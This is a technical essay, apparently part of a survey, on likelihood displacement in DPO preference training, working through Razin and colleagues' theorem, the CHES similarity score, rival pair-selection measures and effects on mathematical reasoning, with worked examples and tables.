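Suppose a model has a three-word vocabulary and uses two-number vectors. The hidden embedding is (0.5, 0.2), and the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 3) for "Yes". The scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the probabilities are about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. We train the model to prefer "No" over "Never".

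Here u − v is (0, 1), so the step pushes the hidden embedding straight up along the second coordinate. With k set to 1, this leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. The weighted average of these changes is +0.48, so "No" loses 0.48 of log-probability through the hidden embedding. It regains 0.27 through the unembeddings. The theorem's five terms give the same total:

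| Term | Contribution to "No" |
|---|---|
| Length of the chosen unembedding, (1 − p)‖u‖² | +0.60 |
| Length of the rejected unembedding, q‖v‖² | +0.66 |
| Length of the hidden embedding, (1 − p + q)‖h‖² | +0.27 |
| Similarity of the two tokens, −(1 − p + q) u·v | −0.93 |
| Alignment of "Yes" with u − v | −0.81 |
| Total | −0.21 |

Over the same step, "Never" changes by −1.79 and "Yes" by +2.50. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1.58, so the loss falls, but the largest increase goes to "Yes", which is in neither response.

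### Why the hidden embedding has to move

If we freeze the hidden embedding h in this example, only the +0.27 remains and "No" becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that, with h fixed, training on a single pair of one-token answers never lowers the chosen token's probability, because only the theorem's third term remains.

When the hidden embedding is frozen, training on a preference pair changes only two scores. The chosen token's score rises, the rejected token's score falls, and all other scores stay the same, so the chosen token's probability must increase. Training on "No" over "Never" can therefore make "Yes" overtake "No" only by changing the hidden embedding that the tokens share.

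Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* offers a rival explanation of likelihood displacement, the "squeezing effect", in which lowering a rejected token's probability shifts that probability onto tokens that are already likely. Razin and colleagues object that the analysis of this effect keeps the embedding frozen, and that under this condition the simultaneous upward push on the chosen token always outweighs the squeezing effect.

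### How much of this is similarity?

The theorem shows that similarity contributes to displacement but cannot cause it alone when the two unembeddings have equal length. In that case u·v cannot exceed the squared length, so the similarity term can at most cancel the first two terms, and the chosen token's probability falls only if other tokens lower it. In the worked example, too, the three terms that involve only u and v add up to +0.33, and the probability of "No" falls because of "Yes".

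Moving the two tokens closer together can also turn the fall into a rise. If "Never" is at (1, −0.1), close to "No", and everything else stays the same, the inner product u·v is still 1, but u − v is a tenth of its former length. Training on the pair now barely moves the hidden embedding, "Yes" gains little, and "No" rises by 0.22. A larger u·v worsens the fall if every other term stays fixed, which is how Razin and colleagues state the result, but two vectors cannot move closer together without changing other terms in the formula.

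For the six pairs in the experiment, the researchers split u − v into a component parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a component perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component was longer in every pair, which fits their account of why probability can go to unrelated or opposite words. The lengths ranged from 0.71 perpendicular and 0.67 parallel for Llama's "Sure" over "Yes" to 3.14 perpendicular and 0.16 parallel for Gemma's "No" over "Never". The Llama figures are close to what two unrelated vectors of equal length would give. Gemma's pair had by far the most uneven split, but the smallest fall in the chosen token's probability of the six under the main DPO setup.

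A more direct check would be to calculate the theorem's whole expression at each step and see whether its sign matched the rises and falls. Razin and colleagues do not report this check for these runs. The match might be loose, because a step in a network can move the hidden embedding much further relative to the unembeddings than the theorem assumes, and in a different direction. The optimizer, RMSProp, also rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so the steps did not follow the gradient exactly. The theorem shows that a trainable hidden embedding makes the fall possible, but it is a weaker guide to how far a given token's probability will fall in a given model.

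### Why GPT-2's one-word answers gained

These results seem to conflict with the sentiment experiment, where Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small and the correct one-token label became more likely. They had predicted this increase by assuming that the hidden embeddings were frozen, but the experiment did not freeze them. The cosine between the two labels' gradients was positive at first. It would have been negative from the first step if only the unembeddings had been trained and the two labels had held nearly all the probability. Part of the network below the unembeddings was evidently pushing both labels in the same direction early in training, as the theorem allows.

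The results conflict partly because the two groups measured the change differently. Yuan and colleagues followed the overall course of the log-probability, while Razin and colleagues looked for the largest drop at any point in a run. By the end of the run, the chosen token's log-probability had also risen in most of the single-prompt settings.

Competition from other tokens may also have differed. The GPT-2 task had only two labels, and Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model before DPO. If that left almost all the probability on "positive" and "negative", any third token started with very little. When two tokens hold all the probability, a growing margin between them must raise the chosen token's probability. The Persona fine-tuning spread nine labels across the prompts and was light enough that OLMo's "Yes" still began at about 0.09. A token that starts with little probability can still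 overtake the chosen one if training continues long enough on the same pair. Llama's "Yes", for example, fell from 0.99 to 0.03 as lower-case versions of the word took over. GPT-2 was trained on many messages rather than for 100 steps on one.

The other messages may have helped too. Razin and colleagues extend their theorem to several prompts with one-token answers by adding a term for each additional pair, proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. In the sentiment data, another happy message contributes +(1 − p + q) times that inner product to the label "positive" on a happy prompt. An unhappy message, which has "positive" as its rejected label, contributes −(1 − p + q) times the inner product. If the data are balanced and the pairs have equal influence, the total is positive as long as the hidden embeddings of happy messages are more similar to one another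 than to those of unhappy messages. Fine-tuning on sentiment labels should produce this pattern.

None of these explanations has been tested directly. Training GPT-2 on a single message for 100 steps and recording the probability of every token would separate the effect of the other messages from that of the missing competitors.

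## Similarity measured across whole responses: the CHES score

Most responses in preference data have dozens or hundreds of tokens. Razin and colleagues extended their one-token theorem to such responses and used the result to derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, a single number for each pair of chosen and rejected responses. Their theory predicts that the higher the score, the more the chosen response's log-probability falls.

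### Hidden embeddings as free parameters

Razin and colleagues again assume, as in the one-token theorem, that training can adjust each hidden embedding directly, so they don't have to track every parameter in the network. Theorists call this assumption the unconstrained features model and have used it to study other behavior of neural networks.

Under this assumption, every stretch of text has its own hidden embedding. Once two responses diverge, the text before each later token differs, so training can change the chosen response's later embeddings without affecting the rejected response. The responses still share the token unembeddings, the embedding at the end of the prompt, and those of any common opening.

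Training against the rejected response can therefore affect the chosen response's later tokens only through the unembeddings. The size of this effect depends on the model's prediction error at each position. This error is a list with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry for the token that comes next is one minus its probability, and the entry for any other token is the negative of its probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the first one comes next, the prediction error is (0.6, −0.3, −0.3).

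To make the actual token more likely, a training step adds a multiple of the current hidden embedding to each token's unembedding, proportional to that token's entry in the prediction error. To make the actual token less likely, the step subtracts the same amounts. Either step also changes the scores at other positions, in proportion to the inner product of the two positions' hidden embeddings. If the embeddings are perpendicular, the scores at the other position don't change, and if they are nearly equal, the scores at both positions change by nearly the same amounts.

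### The theorem for longer responses

Let h(i) be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the chosen response's i-th token, and e(i) the prediction error there. Let g(j) and f(j) be the same quantities for the rejected response's j-th token. For one small training step on a single pair whose first tokens differ, the theorem gives

change in chosen ≈ k { F + G + Σ [e(i)·e(i′)] [h(i)·h(i′)] − Σ [e(i)·f(j)] [h(i)·g(j)] }

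where k is the same positive factor as before.

- F is the effect of moving the prompt's hidden embedding, which the one-token theorem already describes. It can be negative.
- G is the effect of moving the chosen response's own later embeddings. It is never negative.
- The first sum covers every pairing of two positions in the chosen response, including each position with itself.
- The second sum covers every pairing of a chosen position with a rejected one.

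If the responses share an opening, F applies to the first tokens where they differ.

For one-token answers, the two sums together equal (1 − p + q)‖h‖². This term guarantees a gain for the chosen token when the hidden embedding is frozen. With longer responses, the same part of the formula can be negative, so the chosen response can lose probability even if the hidden embeddings are frozen.

### What the coefficients measure

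Each inner product of hidden embeddings is multiplied by a coefficient, the inner product of the corresponding prediction errors, which ranges from −2 to 2. If the same token comes next at both positions, the coefficient cannot be negative. If different tokens come next, it is positive when the model gave probability to the same wrong tokens at both positions, and negative when the model gave each position's actual next token a high probability at the other position.

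The pair "The train leaves at noon from platform four" and its copy with "midnight" gives examples of both signs.

| Positions compared | Prediction errors | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| "noon" and "midnight" | (0.6, −0.3, −0.3) and (−0.4, 0.7, −0.3) | −0.36 |
| Shared later token with probabilities 0.85 and 0.70 | (0.15, −0.15) and (0.30, −0.30) | +0.09 |
| Shared later token with probabilities 0.99 and 0.98 | (0.01, −0.01) and (0.02, −0.02) | +0.0004 |

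Similar hidden embeddings in the two responses lower the chosen response's probability when the coefficient is positive and raise it when the coefficient is negative. The coefficient is negative at the differing word, for example, where both responses have the same hidden embedding and lowering the probability of "midnight" raises that of "noon".

### Setting every coefficient to one

Razin and colleagues measured the coefficients for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm datasets. On average, just over 69% were positive. The researchers then set every coefficient to 1 and left out F and G.

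With the coefficients gone, the double sums simplify. Let a be the sum of the chosen response's hidden embeddings and b the sum of the rejected response's. The first sum becomes ‖a‖² and the second becomes a·b. The score is the second minus the first, so that a higher value predicts a larger fall:

CHES score = a·b − ‖a‖²

This has the same form as the condition for a single training step, where the chosen response loses probability when c·r exceeds ‖c‖². Here, the summed hidden embeddings replace the gradients.

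The simplification discards both the signs and the sizes of the coefficients. In the table above, 0.0004 and −0.36 both become 1. Roughly three in ten coefficients were not positive, a share that Razin and colleagues call "not negligible". They justify the simplification on the grounds that the score successfully predicts which pairs lose the most probability.

All the coefficients could equal one only if the prediction error were the same vector of length 1 at every position. The error's only positive entry is for the actual next token, so both responses would have to consist of the same token repeated. The score is therefore more a rule of thumb suggested by the theorem than a close approximation to it.

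The CHES score misses some of the effects already described. When both answers are one token long, each has only the prompt's hidden embedding, so a equals b and the score is zero for every such pair, including "No" over "Never". The terms that explained the fall of "No" were in F.

The score also doesn't capture the effect of a shared ending. In the train example, the simplified analysis in effect assumes that the two responses have equal hidden embeddings at matching positions. So a equals b again, and the score is zero even when the ending is long enough to make the chosen response lose probability. That loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each later token, which is reflected only in the coefficients.

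In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) adapted the theorem to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to one question. They kept the coefficients, which weight each inner product of hidden embeddings by the similarity of the prediction errors. This let them estimate how much each token of an incorrect answer holds back the likelihood of a correct one.

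*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools, and points out that incorrect responses get larger weights when the model assigns them low probability. The prediction error for a token with a probability of 0.05 is at least 13 times as long as that for a token with a probability of 0.95. A longer prediction error increases a coefficient's magnitude, whether the coefficient is positive or negative, so an unlikely rejected token has more influence but does not always do more harm.

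### The score as geometry

The formula can also be written as

CHES score = a·(b − a)

If the two responses are identical, b − a is zero and so is the score. The score is positive only if b extends further than a in the direction of a. The component of b perpendicular to a does not affect the score. The table shows the scores for several values of b when a is (2, 0).

| b | Cosine between a and b | CHES score |
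|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1.9, 0) | 1 | −0.2 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | +2 |
| (3, 5) | 0.51 | +2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −4 |

If the lengths of a and b stay fixed, the score rises as their directions become more alike. But identical responses do not get the highest score. For example, the vector (3, 5) scores higher than an exact copy of a, even though it points well away from a.

Near-identical pairs usually score close to zero because their summed embeddings differ only by what changes after the first differing token, so b − a tends to be small. In a dataset with large positive and large negative scores, such pairs would fall in the middle. Edit distance would rank the same pairs as the most similar, so the two measures can differ sharply in which pairs they mark as risky.

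Unlike edit distance, the score depends on which response is chosen. Swapping the labels gives b·(a − b), and the two scores add up to −‖a − b‖², so if one is positive, the other must be negative.

### The effect of length

Because a and b are sums over tokens, longer responses tend to have longer vectors. Suppose every token in both responses has the same hidden embedding m. If the chosen response has 2 tokens and the rejected one has 4, then a = 2m and b = 4m, and the score is 2m·2m, or +4‖m‖². Swapping the lengths changes the score to 4m·(−2m), or −8‖m‖², even though the tokens are just as similar.

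Razin and colleagues found that for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. A longer rejected response therefore adds mostly positive terms to a·b. The rejected response was often the longer one in the pairs with the highest scores, while the chosen response was often longer in the pairs with the lowest scores.

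A high or low score may have little to do with similarity in the everyday sense, as two of the paper's examples for Llama-3-8B show. One of the ten highest-scoring pairs answers a word problem about the price of two birdhouses. The chosen response reaches the right answer, $32, in 210 tokens, while the rejected one runs to 425 tokens, with needless proportions and invented assumptions. One of the ten lowest-scoring pairs responds to a request for a crab bisque recipe. The chosen response is a 508-token recipe, and the rejected one is just a title and a confidence rating, totaling 16 tokens. If every token had the same embedding m, the lengths alone would give these pairs scores of about +45,000‖m‖² and −250,000‖m‖².

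The effect of length on the score partly reflects how DPO works. DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so a long rejected response has more tokens that can lower the chosen response's probability. The theorem has more terms for the same reason. But a high score alone could mean either that the responses are alike or that the rejected one is just long.

Razin and colleagues therefore defined a length-normalized CHES score, which they use when removing pairs from a dataset so as not to favor particular lengths. It replaces each sum with an average. If the chosen response has n tokens and the rejected one has n′, the score is

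length-normalized CHES score = (a/n)·(b/n′) − ‖a/n‖²

When every token has the embedding m, both averages equal m, and the score is zero whichever response is longer.

The CHES score and its length-normalized version can have opposite signs. Suppose the chosen response has the hidden embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the rejected one has (1, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1). The first embedding is the same in both because it comes from the prompt. The sums are (2, 1) and (2, 3), so the CHES score is (2, 1)·(0, 2) = +2. The averages are (1, 0.5) and about (0.67, 1), so the length-normalized score is about −0.08.

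Averaging brings the score closer to an ordinary measure of similarity. If all responses had average embeddings of the same length, the highest possible score would be zero, and only pairs with equal averages would reach it. But the normalized score no longer follows from the theorem for DPO, because that theorem contains sums. It fits better with SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by the number of tokens. If we again set the coefficients to one for SimPO's loss, the predicted fall in the chosen response's log-probability is proportional to n times the normalized score.

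### Computing the score

Calculating a pair's score requires no training. One runs the model on the prompt followed by the chosen response, saves the hidden embedding from which the model predicts each response token, and adds these vectors up. After doing the same for the rejected response, one needs only a subtraction and an inner product to get the score. Razin and colleagues say that scoring a dataset takes a single forward pass, meaning that the model processes each text once and never computes a gradient. The gradient inner product c·r requires much more computation, because each gradient has one entry for every parameter in the model.

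The same forward pass also gives the next-token probabilities that determine the coefficients. Weighting the sums would therefore require more arithmetic but no gradients. Razin and colleagues tested only the version with every coefficient set to one, so their results don't show how much the simplification reduces accuracy.

A CHES score depends on the model as well as the pair, as Razin and colleagues note in the slides for a talk. Two models compute different hidden embeddings for the same text, so they can rank the same pairs differently. Their embeddings can also differ in size. Doubling every embedding quadruples every score without changing the ranking, so a score of 1,000 in one model can't be compared with 1,000 in another. The experiments instead ranked the pairs separately for each model.

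A score above zero also does not mean that the chosen response must lose probability. The omitted terms F and G could outweigh a positive score or add to a negative one.

Fine-tuning changes a model's hidden embeddings, so scores computed before supervised fine-tuning may be out of date when DPO begins. Scores can also go out of date during DPO. The theorem holds at every moment of training, but it uses the embeddings and probabilities at that moment, so a score computed once before DPO describes only the first step.

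### From one step to a full run

The theory gives the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes at a given moment. The total change over a training run depends on how that rate develops and how quickly the pair's influence fades as its margin grows. Even when a pair has a high initial CHES score, its chosen response can lose little log-probability overall if the model separates the two responses quickly.

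The simplified case where every token has the embedding m illustrates this. If the coefficients are one and F and G are zero, the chosen response loses log-probability at a rate proportional to a·(b − a), and the margin grows at a rate proportional to ‖b − a‖². The table gives both rates in units of ‖m‖².

| Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | CHES score | Growth in margin | Chosen loss per unit of margin |
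|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 300 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.5 |

At first, the pair with the 300-token response loses log-probability 20 times as fast. But if training continued until both pairs had gained the same margin, the pair with the 110-token response would have lost 20 times as much. The score can therefore rank pairs correctly by early loss but wrongly by loss over a long run. Real embeddings vary and change during training, so this reversal may not happen in practice, but a theory of instantaneous change cannot rule it out. Razin and colleagues list this focus as a limitation, along with the omission of the network's architecture.

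The score also treats each pair as if the model trained on nothing else. Razin and colleagues extend the one-token theorem to several prompts and show that a pair can lower the probability of another prompt's chosen answer even if the pair doesn't contain that answer. Suppose the chosen answer to one prompt is "Yes", and another prompt has the pair "Sure" over "Maybe". If the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, training on the second pair also raises "Sure" and lowers "Maybe" on the first prompt. "Yes" then loses probability if the model already assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on that prompt. This interference may be common, because all the inner products between prompts in the Persona subset were positive.

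Finally, the score does not show which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues derived a similar formula for any third response, which depends on how its hidden embeddings align with those of the chosen and rejected responses. They could not identify a typical sign for the formula's coefficients, so they could not characterize in general which responses gain. Two pairs with the same CHES score could therefore differ in whether the displacement is benign or catastrophic.

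## Which measures of similarity predict the fall

Razin and colleagues tested three measures of similarity, including the CHES score, by ranking real preference data with each measure and training models on different parts of each ranking. Only the CHES score predicted which chosen responses would lose the most probability, but this may be partly due to the lengths of the responses.

### The percentile test

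The researchers used 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 human-labeled pairs from AlpacaFarm. They removed pairs with an empty response, an empty prompt or a very long prompt, and truncated every input to 512 tokens. They then computed each pair's CHES score separately for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

The researchers took five subsets of 512 pairs from each ranking: the lowest-scoring pairs, the highest-scoring pairs, and groups centered on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained the model on each subset separately for one pass and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses. Each update used 32 pairs, so a run had only 16 updates. They ran every setting three times.

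On UltraFeedback, the change in the chosen responses' log-probability followed the CHES ranking exactly, from a large loss in the highest-scoring subset to some gain in the lowest-scoring one. If the score had no bearing on the outcome, five subsets would fall in this order about once in 120 tries. The researchers report similar findings on AlpacaFarm with both DPO and IPO. They ran IPO and OLMo-1B only on that dataset. Raising the learning rate fivefold or halving it gave similar results.

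The two other measures, normalized edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, did not predict the change in the chosen responses' probability. In almost every subset taken from these rankings, that probability rose on average, and the few falls were small.

If a ranking is unrelated to the outcome, each of its subsets behaves like a random sample of the data. The widespread gains therefore suggest that, after so little training, gains in some pairs outweigh falls in others, so a typical sample of these pairs shows no displacement on average.

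The test covers only the start of training, where a theory of instantaneous change should work best, so the ranking might not hold after hundreds of updates.

The test also compares averages over 512 pairs, and a score can rank five averages correctly while predicting individual pairs poorly. Interference between pairs could have added to the falls, because each subset contained only pairs with similar scores. A more demanding test would train on the whole dataset and compare each pair's score with the change in the likelihood of its chosen response.

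### How much of the score is length

The percentile test used the original CHES score rather than the length-normalized version. Pairs with a longer rejected response tend to have higher scores, so the subsets differed in response length as well as similarity.

Some algebra separates the two influences. If the chosen response has n tokens, the rejected one has n′, and a/n is the chosen response's average hidden embedding, then

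CHES score = n(n′ − n) ‖a/n‖² + n n′ × (length-normalized CHES score)

The first part depends on the two token counts and the size of the chosen response's average embedding. The rejected response's content affects only the second part. In the earlier example with a two-token chosen response and a three-token rejected one, the first part is +2.5 and the second is −0.5, so their sum, the CHES score of +2, is positive only because the rejected response is longer.

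The length part can easily outweigh the other part. For example, if the two average embeddings have the same norm and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the length part is larger whenever the token counts differ by more than a tenth of the rejected response's length.

The examples in Razin and colleagues' paper look much like the pairs that would score highest if only length mattered. Such a pair would have a rejected response that filled the 512-token limit and a chosen response half as long, or somewhat under 256 tokens after allowing for the prompt. The paper prints one of the ten highest-scoring pairs for each model, and the chosen responses have 255, 268 and 210 tokens. The rejected response has 564 tokens before truncation in Gemma's pair and 425 in Llama's.

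At the other extreme, the lowest score would go to a pair whose chosen response fills the limit and whose rejected response is very short. In OLMo's low-scoring example, the chosen response has 483 tokens and the rejected one has 93. In Llama's, the crab bisque recipe, the counts are 508 and 16. The printed examples are close to the extremes that token counts alone would predict, but they are too few to show how strongly length and score correlate across the dataset.

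Length could produce the observed order even if the responses in high-scoring pairs were no more alike than those in other pairs, because a longer rejected response has more tokens that can lower the chosen response's probability. Unlike the CHES score, edit distance and the inner product of the last hidden embeddings could not reflect this effect. They stay the same if one swaps the chosen and rejected labels, so they cannot distinguish a pair with a long rejected response from one with a long chosen response.

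The last hidden embedding was a weak competitor for another reason. The model computes it after reading the entire response, but the sums in the theorem stop at the embedding from which the model predicts the final token. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect this measure to work.

Razin and colleagues did not include length as a baseline. A fair comparison would rank the same pairs by n(n′ − n), which requires only counting tokens, and by the length-normalized CHES score. It would also repeat the test on pairs of similar length, such as those in which both responses have 200 to 250 tokens. If the CHES score still predicted the falls among those pairs, differences in length could not explain the result.

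Measuring the change in log-probability per token would also help, because a long chosen response can gain or lose more in total than a short one. So would computing the gradient quantity c·r − ‖c‖², which gives the first-step fall directly. This takes a lot of compute for a whole dataset, but a few hundred pairs would be enough to show how much less accurate the CHES score is.

### Why edit distance failed on chat data

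The finding that edit distance predicts displacement poorly is consistent with the analysis of pairs that differ in one token. Razin and colleagues accept that Pal and colleagues showed, in controlled settings, that a small edit distance can lead to displacement. Their own result concerns ordinary chat data, where few pairs are that close.

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) collected responses from several models to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and paired them in different ways. The average edit distance between paired responses ranged from 370 to 542 tokens. When they chose pairs partly for their closeness from a pool of candidate responses, the averages still ranged from 339 to 458. Razin and colleagues used different responses, and these averages could include a few near-identical pairs. But if the percentile test's data were similar, the ranking by edit distance mostly compared pairs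 that differed a great deal with pairs that differed even more, and the one-token analysis makes no prediction about such pairs.

Edit distance also ignores where the difference lies. Replacing "noon" with "midnight" gives an edit distance of one in both "The train leaves at noon from platform four" and "The train leaves from platform four at noon". In the first sentence, three shared words follow the difference and can lose probability, while in the second, none do. Edit distance doesn't reflect how confidently the model predicts the shared words either, which determines how much probability they can lose.

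The short training runs may also have hidden the effect, since the chosen response in a near-identical pair may lose little probability in 16 updates even if it would lose a lot over a longer run. The percentile test is therefore poor evidence about such pairs under any similarity measure.

### Closeness in probability

Another line of work selects pairs by how likely the model finds each response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, suggest that likelihood displacement can come from "noisy" pairs, in which the model gives the chosen and rejected responses similar likelihoods. The extended version of that work, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), states the rule exactly. A pair is noisy if

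| log-probability of chosen − log-probability of rejected | ≤ 3

under the reference model. At the threshold, one response is about 20 times as likely as the other. "Noisy" here does not mean that the preference label is wrong. The method trains on the remaining pairs with DPO or a similar loss and handles the noisy ones separately.

A gap of 3 is small for responses of ordinary length. If both responses have 300 tokens, their average log-probabilities per token can differ by at most 0.01. The rule therefore probably favors short responses, because they have fewer tokens over which a gap can build up.

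Huang and Goyal measured the same gap alongside edit distance. The table shows their averages, with the gap calculated under two different reference models.

| Models that wrote the responses | Edit distance | Gap under LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Gap under LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 427 | 32 | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 434 | – | 120 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 370 | 92 | 85 |
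| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 526 | 159 | 176 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | 542 | 226 | 228 |

The two measures can disagree. Gemma's pairs are closer in wording than LLaMA-2's own, but their average gap under LLaMA-2 is almost three times as large. More generally, Huang and Goyal point out that two responses can differ greatly in wording and still have similar probabilities, or the reverse.

The gap also differs from the kinds of similarity in the theory, because two responses can have similar probabilities without having similar gradients or hidden embeddings. A model might give "Yes" and "No" the same probability when asked whether a statement is true, which makes the gap zero for two opposite answers. The false copy of the job-interview summary shares almost all its words with the original, but if a model gives the true salary more than 20 times the probability of the false one, the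 pair could easily fall outside the noisy set.

A small gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses does not give a pair more influence at the start of DPO. The loss subtracts this gap, so if training starts from the reference model, every pair has the same initial loss and weight. The starting probabilities can still affect displacement through the prediction errors, but those errors depend on the individual token probabilities, which can differ greatly between responses with the same total log-probability.

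The ComPO papers mostly assume the link between small gaps and displacement rather than test it. Chen and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues and Razin and colleagues for the claim that similar responses cause displacement, but Pal's group studied edit distance and Razin's studied hidden embeddings. The 2025 paper also says that Razin and colleagues' remedy was to remove pairs with small CHES scores, when they removed pairs with high ones. The 2026 version no longer contains this error.

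In the 2026 paper, the researchers used DPO to train four models without the low-gap pairs, two based on Mistral-7B and two on Llama-3-8B, and compared each with a version trained on all pairs. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline model's, changed by between −0.30 and +0.33 percentage points. The paper concludes that the gap appears to be an "imperfect proxy" for how ambiguous a pair is, and that the CHES score may separate pairs more accurately.

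These benchmark scores do not show whether the low-gap pairs had been losing probability. The researchers tracked log-probabilities for one noisy pair on each of two models, but only under ComPO's update. The chosen response's log-probability held steady or rose slightly, for example from −46.761 to −46.728. Without a DPO run on the same pairs, we cannot tell whether DPO would have lowered it. Training on low-gap and high-gap pairs separately, as in the percentile test, would provide the missing evidence.

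### Closeness in quality

Huang and Goyal estimate the difference in quality with a reward margin, which is the chosen response's score from a reward model minus the rejected one's. To measure how much of the difference between two responses is worth learning, they divide a rescaled version of this margin by the sum of the edit distance, the log-probability gap and a small constant. They compare the result with gains on chat benchmarks, but they do not compare it or any of its components with changes in the chosen response's log-probability.

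The theory gives no direct reason to expect a small difference in quality to cause a fall. Two equally good answers may share little wording, and a correct proof may differ from a much worse one by a single wrong sign. Quality might still matter indirectly, for instance if responses that raters find hard to rank also tend to have similar hidden embeddings.

The table compares all these measures by what they require and what evidence links them to the fall in ordinary chat data.

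| Measure | Requires running a model | Changes if the labels swap | Evidence on the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHES score | Yes | Yes | Predicted the order of subsets |
| Length-normalized CHES score | Yes | Yes | Not in the percentile test |
| Token counts alone | No | Yes | Not in the percentile test |
| Normalized edit distance | No | No | Did not predict it |
| Inner product of last hidden embeddings | Yes | No | Did not predict it |
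| Reference model's log-probability gap | Yes | No | Assumed in the ComPO work |
| Reward margin | Yes, a reward model | Yes | Not compared with the fall |

### Newer models

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the percentile test on newer models. The closest later use of the score is in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), which questions discarding difficult pairs. One of its experiments used CHES scores to remove a set proportion of pairs from UltraFeedback, then compared how well the resulting models performed. This tests filtering as a remedy, but not whether the score predicts the fall.

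The 2026 ComPO paper covers newer models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, but reports only benchmark results for them. Deng and colleagues adapt the theory to GRPO, but their work concerns groups of sampled answers and does not rank preference pairs.

Repeating the experiment with another model could give a different result because the score depends on the model's hidden embeddings. If fewer of their inner products were positive than in Llama-3-8B, a longer rejected response would add less to the score, and the ranking could change even on the same dataset.

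## Mathematical and multi-step reasoning

Correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problem tend to use the same notation and begin with the same calculations, and they may diverge at a single mistake. According to *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024), which proposes an alternative to DPO, answers to mathematics problems vary less than answers to other prompts. Mathematical preference datasets therefore contain many highly similar pairs, some of which differ in only one token.

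In one of the paper's examples, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, yet the log-probabilities of the two solutions differ by only 1.2. That figure matches the base-10 logarithm of 0.8/0.05; the natural logarithm is about 2.8. At either value, the ComPO rule would classify the pair as noisy, even though it is clear which solution is correct.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason why DPO may penalize incorrect solutions too heavily. If the correct solution is always preferred to the incorrect one, the loss reaches its minimum only when the incorrect solution's probability is zero, however large β is. The paper argues that this penalty can make the whole model worse because the two solutions share many tokens.

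### Correct tokens in a wrong solution

Suppose the problem is to find how many pens Mia has left after buying 4 packs of 6 and giving away 5. The chosen response is "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. Mia has 19 pens left." The rejected response is identical except that both 19s are replaced with 18. DPO lowers the log-probability of the whole rejected response, so it penalizes every token in it.

| Part of the rejected response | Is it correct? | Does the chosen response cancel the penalty? |
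|---|---|---|
| "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 =" | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| "18" | No | No |
| ". Mia has" | Yes | Only partly, because the text before it differs |
| "18" | Wrong answer, but copied correctly from the line before | No |
| "pens left." | Yes | Only partly, because the text before it differs |

The only reasoning mistake is the first "18". The second "18" correctly carries that result forward. The words around the second "18" are also correct, and they can lose probability in the chosen response through the shared-ending effect that Yuan and colleagues described, though the loss may be tiny for such a predictable ending.

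Solutions that a model writes separately rarely match this closely. The rejected response might instead be "First find the total: 6 × 4 = 24 pens. Taking away 5 leaves 18." The two responses differ from the first token, so no penalty cancels exactly. DPO penalizes the rejected response's correct plan and multiplication, and the effect on the chosen response depends on how closely the gradients for the two versions of each step align. Step-level preference pairs avoid penalizing the steps before the error because they compare two continuations of the same partial solution.

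*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling language models, describes a DPO loss computed only on format-specific text, so that training does not penalize valid reasoning in rejected responses.

### Where the lost probability goes

When training lowers the probability of the chosen response in a chat about travel plans, that probability may shift to another good response. Razin and colleagues argue that this is much less likely in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) likewise notes that reasoning problems have far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones.

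This applies more to final answers than to full solutions. Mia's problem has one correct answer, but a model can explain it in many ways. If the chosen response loses probability to "She bought 24 pens and kept 19", the model is as likely to be right as before. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability therefore does not show that the model solves fewer problems. Testing that requires having the model solve new problems and checking its answers.

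### Early reports of harm to mathematics

Razin and colleagues list four papers from 2024 in which DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. One of them, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), used Llama-2-70B-Chat to write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems from GSM8K. It then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The paper used the same method on MATH, which contains competition problems, and ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions.

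They compared ordinary DPO with a version that adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, a second loss that directly raises the chosen response's probability. The table shows the share of test questions each model answered correctly.

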